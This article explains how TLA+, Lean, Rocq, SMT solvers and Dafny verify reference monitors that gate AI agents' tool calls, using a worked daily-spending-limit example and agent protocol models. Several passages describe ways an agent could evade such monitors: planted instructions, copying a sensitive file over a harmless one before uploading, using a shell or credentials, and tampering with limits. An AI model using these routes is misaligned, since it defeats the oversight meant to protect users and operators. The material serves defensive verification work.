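# Formal specification and proof tools for AI safety: TLA+, Rocq (Coq), Lean and SMT solvers applied to action invariants

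## Invariants, preconditions and proof obligations

Formal specification means writing down, in a mathematical language, what a computer system does or must do. Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that the system conforms to that specification. Hardware designers and developers of cryptographic libraries have used these methods for years, and in 2026 several research groups applied them to AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that send a message, issue a refund, delete a file or move money. The model writes a structured request called a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out. The researchers aim to prove that this software never lets through an action that breaks a stated rule, whatever the model outputs.

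Tools often do not check whether a call is permissible. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines customer-service benchmarks in which some tools accept any call with well-formed arguments. An agent can cancel a non-refundable reservation without an error, because the rule against it exists only in a document that the model is instructed to follow. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEANGUARD* that a well-formed call is not necessarily permissible, since permissibility may depend on the state of an account, on earlier actions or on what the customer has agreed to.

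The usual remedy is a reference monitor, a program between the model and its tools that allows or refuses each proposed action. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for such monitors, assumes an attacker who can plant instructions in documents, messages and tool results. The monitor must block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately, so a proof about the monitor cannot assume that the model behaves well. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, by the security blogger joe-b-security, describes the usual approach, which is to treat the model as a process that may return any string at every step. The proof then doesn't depend on the model's training, randomness or intentions, but a verification tool may find attacks that no real model would carry out. This hardly matters for a spending limit, since someone may want overspending ruled out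 even if it is unlikely.

### States, actions and the payments example

Once the model is only a source of arbitrary requests, the rest of the system is a matter of states and transitions. A state is the value of every relevant variable at one moment. An execution, in the account of Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, is an infinite sequence of states in which each state results from a single indivisible action in the state before it. (A program that stops counts as repeating its last state for ever.)

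A small example, with numbers from Sankar and colleagues, has all the parts. An agent may spend at most 100 units a day and has already spent 60. Let s be the amount spent today, so that s = 60. The agent can propose pay(x), where x is a positive whole number, and the effect of a payment is

s′ = s + x

In TLA+, a specification language devised by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, s is the value before the action and s′ is the value after it. Most programmers would write the assignment s := s + x, and in *The Specification Language TLA+*, Lamport (2008) recalls being sceptical when a colleague suggested the equation s′ = s + x instead. An assignment implies that only s changes, whereas the equation does not constrain any other variable. If the daily limit is itself a variable, the specification must add limit′ = limit, because otherwise the formula permits a payment that raises the limit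 to a million.

An action invariant is a statement that must stay true of the system's state or history after every action. Here it is s ≤ 100. A precondition is what must hold before an action is allowable, so that the invariant still holds after it. Nobody has to guess the precondition, because substitution yields it. After the payment the invariant must read s′ ≤ 100. The payment makes s′ equal to s + x. Putting the one into the other gives

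s + x ≤ 100

which mentions only the amount already spent and the amount requested. The monitor can therefore evaluate it before any money moves. With s = 60, pay(70) would bring the total to 130, and the monitor refuses it; pay(40) brings the total to exactly 100, and the monitor allows it. After that every further payment fails until midnight, when s returns to 0. A stricter check, such as a ban on payments above 20 in addition, would protect the invariant equally well but would turn away harmless payments. Computer scientists call the least demanding condition that still does the job the weakest precondition, and s + x ≤ 100 is the weakest one here.

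Some rules depend on past events rather than a running total. Sankar and colleagues give two examples: an agent may change a record only after reading it, and an operation may happen at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. The same method covers these rules if the state includes a log of earlier events.

### The inductive-invariant rule

One correct refusal is no guarantee, since the monitor will face sequences of requests of any length and in any order. The standard way to deal with all of them at once is induction. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, states the rule as a pair of conditions:

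Init ⇒ Inv

Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv′

Init is true of exactly the possible starting states. Next is true of exactly the pairs of old and new states that make up a possible step, so it combines all the system's actions into one formula. Inv is the proposed invariant, and Inv′ is the same formula with a prime on every variable, which makes it a statement about the new state. The sign ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The two conditions are that the invariant holds at the start, and that if it holds before any step, it also holds after that step. Together they imply that the invariant holds in every state the system can reach. A formula that meets both conditions is called an inductive invariant.

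Each of the two lines is a proof obligation, a logical statement that somebody has to prove before anyone can rely on the guarantee. Proving it is called discharging the obligation. The ingredients for the payments example are as follows.

- Init: s = 0
- Next: either s + x ≤ 100 and s′ = s + x for some positive x (a payment), or s′ = s (a refusal), or s′ = 0 (midnight)
- Inv: s ≤ 100

The initial-state obligation is 0 ≤ 100. The step obligation splits into three cases. After a payment, s′ equals s + x, which the precondition bounds by 100. After midnight, s′ is 0. After a refusal, s′ equals s, which is at most 100 because the invariant held before the step. Only the refusal case needs that assumption. Without the precondition in Next, the payment case can't be proved, because s = 60 and x = 70 give s′ = 130.

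Lamport remarks that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive as they stand. Suppose a programmer also keeps the remaining budget in a variable r, which starts each day at 100, and the monitor now allows a payment x only if x ≤ r. Each payment has the effect s′ = s + x and r′ = r − x. Spending s still never exceeds 100, but the proof that every step preserves s ≤ 100 fails, because it must cover every state in which s ≤ 100, including states the system never reaches. One such state is s = 90, r = 50, where the monitor would allow a payment of 50, raising s to 140.

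Strengthening the invariant to s + r = 100 and r ≥ 0 fixes this. A payment takes x from r and adds it to s, so the sum stays at 100, and the check x ≤ r keeps r from going negative. The stronger invariant is therefore inductive, and it implies s ≤ 100. Lamport lists proving this implication as a third obligation, needed whenever the inductive invariant differs from the desired one. Finding the stronger invariant is the hard part, even for experts. Lamport used a new method to check formulas he had believed to be inductive in three of his old specifications, and none of them was. In agent systems, the problem often starts earlier, with an action that is not indivisible, as when two agents both read s = 60 before either pays.

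### Safety and liveness

An action invariant is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider informally describe a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property as stipulating that some "good thing" eventually does. Their formal definitions distinguish the two by whether a finite history can establish a violation. If an execution violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation could undo the violation. For example, once s has passed 100, the limit has failed for that day. With a liveness property, every finite history can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The agent eventually pays every invoice" remains possible however long an invoice has gone unpaid, so nobody can refute it from a finite log.

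Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The division is useful because the two require different proofs: safety requires an invariant, as just shown, while liveness requires a well-foundedness argument. Such an argument typically identifies a quantity, such as the number of unpaid invoices, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

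A reference monitor is well suited to enforcing safety properties because it can refuse the step that would complete the bad thing. It cannot make a model propose a useful payment. A monitor that refuses every request satisfies the spending limit, so Shivakumar and colleagues, in analysing a task that consists of sending one report, search for successful deliveries as well as forbidden ones. "Safety" is also narrower in this technical sense than in everyday use, since an agent can pay 40 units to a swindler without violating any safety property that mentions only the total.

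### Testing, bounded checking and proof

A test runs the system on chosen inputs. Suppose somebody tests the monitor at s = 60 and finds that it refuses pay(70) and allows pay(40), as it should. A monitor mistakenly written with the fixed condition x ≤ 40 would pass both tests, but it would then allow another payment of 40 at s = 100. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception when there are finitely many possible inputs, because one can try them all.

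An agent's inputs are sequences of calls, and a successful run in one order is weak evidence that another order will work. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which a task may delete object A once and object B once. The monitor checks its permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission covers B and the second covers A. If a maintainer widens the first to cover either object, deleting B and then A still works, so a test in that order passes. But deleting A and then B fails, because deleting A uses up the only permission that fits B. The agent can also delete A twice, although the task allows it only once.

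Bounded checking tests every case within set limits, so no one has to choose which cases to try. A model checker explores the reachable states of a model and returns a counterexample when a property fails. If amounts are whole units and requests run from 1 to 100, the payments example has 101 values of s and 100 possible requests at each, or 10,100 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. With the faulty condition x ≤ 40, the checker would return a history of three payments of 40, ending at 120. The result holds only for the model explored, with its particular limit and range of amounts. As joe-b-security warns, it does not cover any path through the real code that the model leaves out.

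Checking an inductive invariant soon becomes unmanageable as models grow. Lamport tried it on the bakery algorithm, which lets processes take turns, with three processes that choose numbers from 0 to 4. Checking that every step preserves the invariant meant covering about 16 trillion combinations of values of the right type, although a laptop could search the reachable states in about ten minutes. Lamport's solution was to start from randomly chosen states. On a specification of Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a value, this found an error in 6 of 10 tries, in about 17 minutes, on a model too large for an ordinary search. But Lamport writes that it "proves nothing" when such sampling finds no error.

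A general proof covers every case without enumerating them. With an arbitrary limit L in place of 100, s + x ≤ L and s′ = s + x imply s′ ≤ L for every limit, amount and history. The proof is the same length whether the limit is ten or a billion. However, a person or a program has to find it. If an attempt gets stuck, the statement may be false, or the proof may only need a stronger invariant that nobody has found yet. It is therefore sensible to run a model checker on a small case before trying to prove the general one.

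### The tools

Most of this work uses four tools or families of tools. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a formula over numbers, strings and other data is satisfiable (some values of its variables make it true) or unsatisfiable (none do). A proof assistant is a language in which people write proofs, together with a program that checks them.

| Tool | What the user writes | What the tool returns | What a failure looks like | Human work |
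|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ with its model checker, TLC | Variables, Init, Next and an invariant, with small values for the constants | A report that no reachable state of this model breaks the invariant | A step-by-step history that ends in the violation | Moderate: the modelling takes thought, the search runs unattended |
| SMT solver, such as Z3 | A formula, usually the assumptions together with the negation of the desired conclusion | "Unsatisfiable" if no counterexample exists | Concrete values, such as s = 60 and x = 70, or no verdict in time | Low for each formula |
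| Lean | Definitions or a program, a theorem about them and a proof | Acceptance of the proof, for all cases | A goal that remains unproved, usually without a counterexample | High by hand, much lower with AI |
| Rocq | The same, often with a formal model of another programming language | The same; it can also extract a runnable program from a proof | The same | High by hand |

Lamport recalls that specifying a system as a list of the properties it should satisfy seemed attractive in the early 1980s, but that it proved impossible to understand what such a list specified as a whole. Lamport therefore began to write specifications as abstract state machines, and TLA+ grew out of that work. According to Lamport's *My Papers About TLA and TLA+*, the underlying logic appeared in 1994 and TLC in 1999. By then, engineers had used TLC to find errors in the memory protocol of a new Compaq multiprocessor.

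Leonardo de Moura created Z3 at Microsoft Research. It combines specialised engines, including one for arithmetic and one for strings, according to Microsoft Research's *Z3* page. De Moura started Lean in 2013. According to a talk by Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops Lean, he did so because a minor edit to the code could break Z3's reasoning in proofs about whole programs, even though the solver had caught thousands of defects at Microsoft. Ullrich, in *Lean*, describes the original plan as automation that users could inspect, unlike a stand-alone solver, which is a black box.

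Rocq is the oldest of the four tools. According to the Rocq Prover project's early history, Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began it in 1984 at the French institute INRIA, and it was called Coq for most of the time since. The Coq Development Team (2024) chose the new name in homage to Rocquencourt, where it was first developed, and version 9.0 completed the change on 12 March 2025.

People place a lot of confidence in Lean and Rocq because, in both, a small program called the kernel checks each finished proof from scratch. The procedures that search for a proof, called tactics, can therefore be complicated and unreliable. Only the kernel needs to be trusted, although it can also contain errors.

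The objection to proof assistants has always been the labour they require, but that objection is weakening. The Lean FRO talk describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker rejects programs with unsafe references to data. The proof is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, with Anthropic's Claude models doing the repairs and the routine cases. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

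## Deciding what to prove and where to place the check

Making proofs easier to write is of little use if the agent can bypass the code they cover. Before writing any invariant, someone has to choose a boundary, a point where ordinary software can detect the agent's actions and still stop them. The boundary also determines which rules make sense, because a monitor can block only actions it can recognise.

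### Choosing the boundary

The prompt is the worst place for a rule. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis that treats agents as operating systems, explains that the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted data the rule should control, so the data can override the rule however carefully it is worded. Using a second model as the monitor only partly solves this problem, because that model also reads text that the agent controls.

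The check could go in the agent framework, the library that runs the model in a loop and carries out its calls. Frameworks come with approval prompts, cancel functions and timeouts, but when Khan (2026) tested six widely used ones in *Stop Means Stop*, none reliably held back actions while a run was paused or stopped. Khan therefore put the gate outside the framework.

Many monitors sit at the tool-call interface. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the monitor suspends the call, works out the resulting state, and then either lets the tool run or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent. This suits pay(x) because the call's name and argument are enough to check the spending rule.

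Checking only the text of a command does not suit a tool that runs shell commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may read a company's inventory file but must not upload it. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should allow the first and refuse the second. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data. It infers actions such as "copy" and "upload" from these calls. Every file has a sensitivity label, which is passed on when the file is copied. Tether applies the command's effects to the real system only if the policy permits them.

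Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on 344 adversarial and 1,590 benign runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. It blocked every attack that was in scope and raised false alarms on 2.3% of benign runs in one benchmark and 5.0% in the other. Some of the excluded attacks worked through background processes or databases that the tracing does not follow, and others did harm without breaking any rule about data flow.

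*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts the check at a cloud provider's interface, which rejects any change made with credentials other than the broker's. *Kairos* (2026) holds outgoing effects at the input/output layer while the agent continues with a stand-in result, and the monitor must tell the agent if it later refuses the effect. A check at a lower boundary generally covers more routes but gives the monitor less information. For example, at the level of system calls, a refund and a weather query both appear as bytes sent to a server.

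### The requirements for a reference monitor

The idea of a reference monitor comes from a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed a malicious user who could run any program, much as recent work assumes a model that may propose any action. The report sets three requirements:

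- The monitor must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and those tests must be demonstrably complete.

Anderson applied them to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it did work on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself was considered the monitor, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

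An agent's spending monitor can fail in the same ways. If the agent also has a shell and can find the bank password, it can pay without invoking the monitor. If it can edit the file that holds the limit, the monitor isn't tamper-proof. A proof that the check s + x ≤ 100 protects the limit doesn't prevent either failure.

The second requirement is hard to establish. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating-system gateway for agent tools, first claimed that all 123 paths went through the gateway, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six system-call paths that bypassed it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that the monitor's coverage is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. The argument must therefore include isolation, such as a sandbox without network access or credentials.

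### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism has access only to the steps so far, so it must evaluate each execution without comparing it with others that might have happened. It can't allow a bad history even if later steps might repair it, because the program might stop at any moment. It must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, as defined in the previous section, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

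A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer," because time keeps passing after the program halts. It could enforce the rule if the rule counted execution steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps.

Schneider represents enforceable rules as small state machines called security automata. The automaton for "send nothing after reading a file" has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops any attempt to send. Connecting this automaton to a real system may be harder than writing it, because the rule holds only if "send" includes every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the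 target".

Secrecy is harder to enforce. A program leaks a secret if its output would have been different had the secret been different, so detecting a leak means comparing several executions. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule. Tether, for example, assumes that if a script reads one file and then writes another, data passed between them, even if none did. This blocks some harmless actions, as does the extra ban on payments above 20 in the previous section.

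*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to tool calls, where the gate must decide before an irreversible action. It requires the gate to stop every violation and never block or alter a compliant sequence of actions. A gate can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise from its memory and the facts supplied to it. It cannot do so for "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot take the money back if no confirmation comes, and refusing the payment might block an agent that was about to confirm. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives does better, which is a reason to build one that delays effects.

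### Six rules sorted

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds 100 a day | Yes | The running total and a trustworthy clock |
| No deletion without a backup | Yes, relative to reports about backups | The latest version of each file that has a backup |
| Read before write | Yes | The set of records the agent has read |
| A confirmation works only once | Yes | The set of confirmations already used |
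| The advice is medically sound | Only approximately | A judgement about meaning |
| The task is eventually finished | No | Knowledge of the future |

The rules on spending, deletion, reading and confirmation are enforceable because a single identifiable action completes each violation, and the monitor can block that action. The monitor can keep the spending total itself, but to check whether a backup exists it depends on an adapter, the code that reads the real environment and supplies the monitor with facts. If the adapter reports a backup from last week and the file changed yesterday, the monitor will allow the deletion, consistent with its proof, and yesterday's changes will be lost. The rule should therefore mention the file's version. The monitor should also be fail-closed, blocking the action when the adapter cannot supply the needed fact.

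The monitor needs only a log to check that a record was read before it was written, although another user may change the record between the read and the write. For confirmations, the monitor has to allow the action and mark the confirmation as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests can both use the same confirmation.

Rules about history are worth the trouble because an attacker can spread a harmful act over several calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an instruction planted in an email can lead an agent through a sequence of calls that each look ordinary. The paper expresses its rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and applies them to the whole log. It also warns that such rules can depend on log entries whose content the attacker can write.

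"The advice is medically sound" has the form of a safety property, since the bad event is sending an unsound message and a monitor could block that message. But we lack a program that can tell which messages are unsound. A language model can act as judge, but its error rates then limit the guarantee. In one of Ray's experiments, a small judge model reduced successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. It did so by blocking 78% of calls, and the agent's success at its tasks fell from 25% to 18%. Someone who wants a proof would do better with a related rule about actions, such as "no message about dosage goes out without a pharmacist's approval". Even this rule needs a reliable way to mark which messages concern dosage, such as a separate tool for sending them.

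A monitor cannot enforce "the task is eventually finished", a liveness property that no execution can violate while it is still running. It can enforce "the agent never takes more than 50 steps" by halting the agent, but that leaves the task unfinished. Schneider finds the same limit with a seller who has taken payment. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller may do nothing.

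### The PocketFlow verification

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied these ideas to PocketFlow, an existing agent framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph of steps, and the chosen action determines which step comes next. They verified the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets its stated conditions.

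Their method covers what they call boundary-enforceable properties. These depend only on the action and its arguments, the resulting external event, and the state of the system, not on what the model's words mean. For PocketFlow they chose three rules: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps.

The Dafny code represents the model as a procedure with no body that returns a value of type Action. Dafny must therefore assume the procedure could return any such value, so the proof has to hold for all of them. This treatment, called havoc, encodes the previous section's assumption that requests are arbitrary.

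Refinement extends the guarantee to the framework by proving that a more abstract specification allows every behaviour of an implementation. Moon and Varshney use a form of refinement called forward simulation, in which a relation R connects the states of an abstract state machine to those of a concrete one. The abstract machine describes permitted behaviour, and the concrete machine describes how the framework operates. The proof obligations are as follows.

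1. The two initial states are related by R.
2. If two states are related and the concrete machine takes a step on action a, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action a, with a matching external event, so that the new states are again related.
3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching concrete step.
4. The abstract machine obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.

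In the payments example, the abstract state could be the total s and the concrete state a list of today's receipts. R holds when the receipts add up to s. If the concrete program appends a receipt for 40, the abstract machine takes the step s′ = s + 40, and R still holds. Since the abstract total never exceeds 100, neither does the sum of the receipts.

Let an arbitrary model emit actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The concrete and abstract machines start in related states, and each concrete step has a matching abstract step on the same action, so by induction some abstract execution has the same sequence of actions. The fourth obligation covers all sequences, so every step of that execution obeys the policy. The third obligation extends this result to the concrete machine. The argument does not depend on how the model picks its actions, so a more capable model does not weaken it.

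Language models wrote the specification and the proofs. A model that can see the code may write a specification that restates what the code does, bugs included, and the proof would then succeed but show little about whether the code is safe. Moon and Varshney therefore set up an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives only a description of the interface and a template for the property. Later steps see the code but cannot change the property. The specification must also pass three checks: it must parse and type-check, the proof must fail when its invariant is emptied of content, and the proof must also fail when a language model plants a plausible error in it.

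They ran this process on two small agents, with and without the barrier. Every proof succeeded, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. For the agent whose actions fitted the template, the barrier made little difference, and the specification written without it was not circular. The other agent read documents from an approved list, and the template had no variable for this. With the barrier, the model expressed the rule in the template's terms by treating each document as a tool call. Without it, the model left the list of tool calls empty, so "every tool call is approved" was true only because there were none. Both versions passed all three gates. Two agents are too few to measure how much the barrier helps, but the empty list shows that a specification can pass every gate and leave the important action unchecked.

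The guarantee also assumes that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. It does not cover direct Python calls, concurrency, timing, or faults in the operating system and hardware. The trusted base, meaning everything the guarantee relies on without proof, includes the code that turns the model's raw text into an Action, the policy, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The method does not address truthfulness or manipulation. PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney acknowledge that if a framework offers a general shell command, the guarantee shrinks to whatever one can prove about that command.

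### A catalogue of agent properties

Someone who doesn't want to start from a blank page can choose from an existing list. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands them to tools or other agents, and the life cycle of each sub-task from creation to completion or failure. They give 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle, all in temporal logic. Two of the host-agent properties are:

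- HP9: AG (invoke(E) → validated(E))
- HP1: AG (request → AF response)

AG means "at every point of every execution" and AF means "eventually, however the execution continues". HP9 (lightly abbreviated here) allows the host agent to invoke an external tool or agent E only if E has passed validation. HP1 requires that every request eventually gets a response. A monitor can use HP9 directly as a precondition. It can't use HP1 this way, for the same reason it can't use "the task is eventually finished", but a model checker can search a model for executions in which a request is never answered.

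Of the 30 properties, 13 restrict which step may come next or what must have happened before it, so they are candidates for a monitor. Another 15 require that something eventually happens. The remaining two state that a certain situation is always reachable. A monitor cannot check these two from one history because, like secrecy, they depend on what other executions are possible.

Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module behind HP9 works correctly, but building one may be harder than proving HP9. HP11 allows a response once the host agent has invoked every sub-task, even if none of them has finished. Allegrini and colleagues also leave extracting such models from real code to future work, so the catalogue's properties are a starting point for a specification, not evidence about any existing system.

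### Which tool for which question

| Question | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can some order or overlap of steps break the rule? | TLA+ | Two agents both read s = 60 before either pays |
| Does this condition on one action's data guarantee the invariant? | SMT solver | Search for s and x that pass the check and give s + x > 100 |
| Is the checking program right for every input and history? | Lean | Prove that the monitor never allows a total above L, for any L |
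| Does the low-level code do what the verified design does? | Rocq, or a program verifier such as Dafny | Show that s + x cannot overflow to a negative number and pass the check |

The divisions are not strict. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agent skills, turns rules about whole histories into SMT queries. A recorded history is finite, so a rule about it can be expanded into a formula that the solver can decide. Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean so that the same definition runs as the monitor and is the subject of the proofs.

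Khan used several tools on a single gate: TLC to search up to 75 million states of a TLA+ model, the TLA+ proof system for general proofs, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. To connect the verified model with the deployed Rust code, Khan ran both on 12 million operations and found no difference. Khan describes this as evidence, not proof, that the code refines the model.

The form of a rule can be a poor guide to the tool it needs. "A confirmation works only once" just requires that the confirmation is not yet in the set of used ones, and an SMT solver would verify this immediately for a single request. The danger is that two requests arrive together, so TLA+ is the better starting point.

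## Checking agent protocols with TLA+

A check can be correct for every single request and still fail when two requests overlap. Suppose agents A and B share the daily budget of 100 units, 60 are already spent, and each agent asks to pay 30. If the monitor checks both requests before paying either, both pass, because 60 + 30 is 90, and the day's total ends at 120. A test would reveal this only if the two requests happened to overlap during the test. A model checker tries every order of checks and payments that the TLA+ model allows.

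### The race as a specification

The specification below describes the faulty monitor. Each request goes through two steps, approval and payment.

```
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES s, pc
vars == <<s, pc>>

Init == s = 60 /\ pc = [a \in {"A", "B"} |-> "idle"]

Approve(a) == /\ pc[a] = "idle"
              /\ s + 30 <= 100
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "approved"]
              /\ s' = s

Pay(a) == /\ pc[a] = "approved"
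          /\ s' = s + 30
          /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "paid"]

Next == \E a \in {"A", "B"} : Approve(a) \/ Pay(a)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

Limit == s <= 100
```

The state consists of s, the amount spent, and pc, which records how far each agent's request has progressed. In the actions Approve(a) and Pay(a), the lines without primes give the conditions for the action, and the lines with primes give its effect. The EXCEPT expression is a copy of pc with only agent a's entry changed. The symbol /\ (∧) means "and", \/ (∨) means "or", and \E means "there is". Next is therefore true of a step in which some agent gets approval or pays. It does not specify which agent goes first, so the specification allows every order.

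In mathematical notation, the line for Spec reads

Spec = Init ∧ □[Next]vars

The box means "always", and the brackets mean that each step either satisfies Next or leaves every variable in vars unchanged. The second kind is called a stuttering step. A refusal is a stuttering step, so this specification needs no separate action for it. Stuttering also makes refinement possible, because a detailed model may need several steps to carry out one abstract payment, and only one of them changes the abstract state.

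All this depends on a complete list of variables. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *TLAPS-Bench* that a MongoDB specification left five of its 25 variables out of `vars`. A step that was supposed to change nothing could therefore change those five.

TLC checks the action invariant, Limit, by starting from Init and following every step that Next allows until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. It searches breadth-first, so the counterexample is as short as possible. The user must first switch off TLC's deadlock check, which would otherwise report the harmless state in which A has paid and B can no longer get approval. Each agent can be idle, approved or paid, so the model has nine reachable states, one of which breaks the limit.

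| Step | Action | s | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 60 | idle | idle |
| 1 | Approve(A) | 60 | approved | idle |
| 2 | Approve(B) | 60 | approved | approved |
| 3 | Pay(A) | 90 | paid | approved |
| 4 | Pay(B) | 120 | paid | paid |

Both approvals were correct when the monitor gave them. The fault is that Pay(B) relies on a total that Pay(A) has since changed.

### Reserving money before paying

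The repair is to set the money aside in the same indivisible step as the check. Let r now stand for the amount reserved but not yet paid. For a positive amount x, there are three actions:

- Reserve(x) requires s + r + x ≤ 100. It sets r′ = r + x and leaves s alone.
- Pay(x) requires x ≤ r. It sets s′ = s + x and r′ = r − x.
- Cancel(x) requires x ≤ r. It sets r′ = r − x and leaves s alone.

At s = 60, agent A reserves 30. When B asks for 30, the monitor computes 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 and refuses, although B could still reserve 10. (LEANGUARD also reserves money before it dispatches a call.)

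TLC would find no violation in this version. A proof for every history needs an inductive invariant and, as in the earlier version with a remaining budget, s ≤ 100 isn't one. The unreachable state s = 90, r = 30 satisfies it, but Pay(30) then leads to s = 120. The formula that works is

s + r ≤ 100 ∧ r ≥ 0

It holds at the start, where s = 60 and r = 0. Reserve raises the sum by x, and its precondition keeps the result within 100. Pay moves x from r to s, so the sum stays the same, and the condition x ≤ r keeps r from going negative. Cancel only lowers the sum. Since r is never negative, s ≤ s + r ≤ 100.

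Adding the midnight reset, which sets s to 0 and leaves reservations in place, breaks this proof. The state s = −50, r = 150 satisfies the formula, even though nobody can spend a negative amount, and after midnight the sum is 150. Adding s ≥ 0 to the formula fixes the proof. Lamport remarks that an inductive invariant almost always has to state what type of value each variable holds, as it does here.

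### TLC, Apalache and TLAPS

Two other tools work on the same specifications as TLC and can go beyond the finite instance that it searches.

Apalache is a symbolic model checker, which means that it doesn't list states one by one. For executions of k steps it makes k + 1 copies of the variables, v₀ to vₖ, and builds a single formula:

Init(v₀) ∧ Next(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ (¬Inv(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬Inv(vₖ))

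The sign ¬ means "not". The formula describes an execution that starts correctly, follows the rules and breaks the invariant at some point. The SMT solver Z3 searches for values that make the formula true, and any such values form a counterexample. In the two-agent race, k = 3 gives no solution and k = 4 gives the trace above. Apalache's *Running the Tool* warns that a bounded search may miss a bug that only appears in a long execution.

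The same method can check an inductive invariant. Cheng and colleagues give AI agents instructions for doing this in three runs, one for each proof obligation. The runs for the initial state and the desired property have length 0. The run for the step obligation has length 1 and starts from any state that satisfies the invariant. For the reservation protocol, if the proposed invariant were s ≤ 100, the step run could return the counterexample s = 90, r = 30. When all three runs succeed, the result covers executions of any length, although tlapl.us' *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker* notes that all data structures must be finite.

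TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, removes the limit on size as well, so a proof of the reservation protocol can hold for any number of agents and any limit L. The user writes a proof in small steps, and TLAPS turns each step into proof obligations and passes them to other provers, including the SMT solver Z3, the proof assistant Isabelle, and LS4 for temporal logic. *TLA Proofs* (2016) describes Isabelle as the most trusted of these. The developers wanted the other provers to produce detailed proofs that Isabelle could recheck, but at that time only Zenon did. An obligation discharged only by an SMT solver therefore adds that solver to the trusted base.

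### Models of the protocols agents use

The payments model is small enough to write from scratch, but deployed agents communicate through public protocols whose rules are spread over long documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) models these two protocols and three others in TLA+.

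They first extracted the clauses that affect behaviour or security (37 for MCP) and noted whether each used "must", "should" or "may". They used these clauses to define three kinds of action: those the protocol allows, harmless outside events such as an expiring token, and those taken by an attacker. A counterexample therefore shows whether the failure requires an attacker.

The properties were 11 security principles of their own. One requires that closing a session revokes its credentials:

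session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

Another invariant requires that an agent delegate only permissions it was originally given. Zheng and Zhang ran TLC separately for each invariant, because TLC would otherwise stop at the first violation. They found 33 violations in the five specifications. They also translated counterexamples into calls to real software libraries and official servers, and ran 42 tests this way.

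*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same five protocols, presents a framework called AgentThread and reports fuller results. Of the 55 combinations of five protocols and 11 checks, 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. The team ran 80 implementation tests, which confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. The other 23 are findings about the specifications alone.

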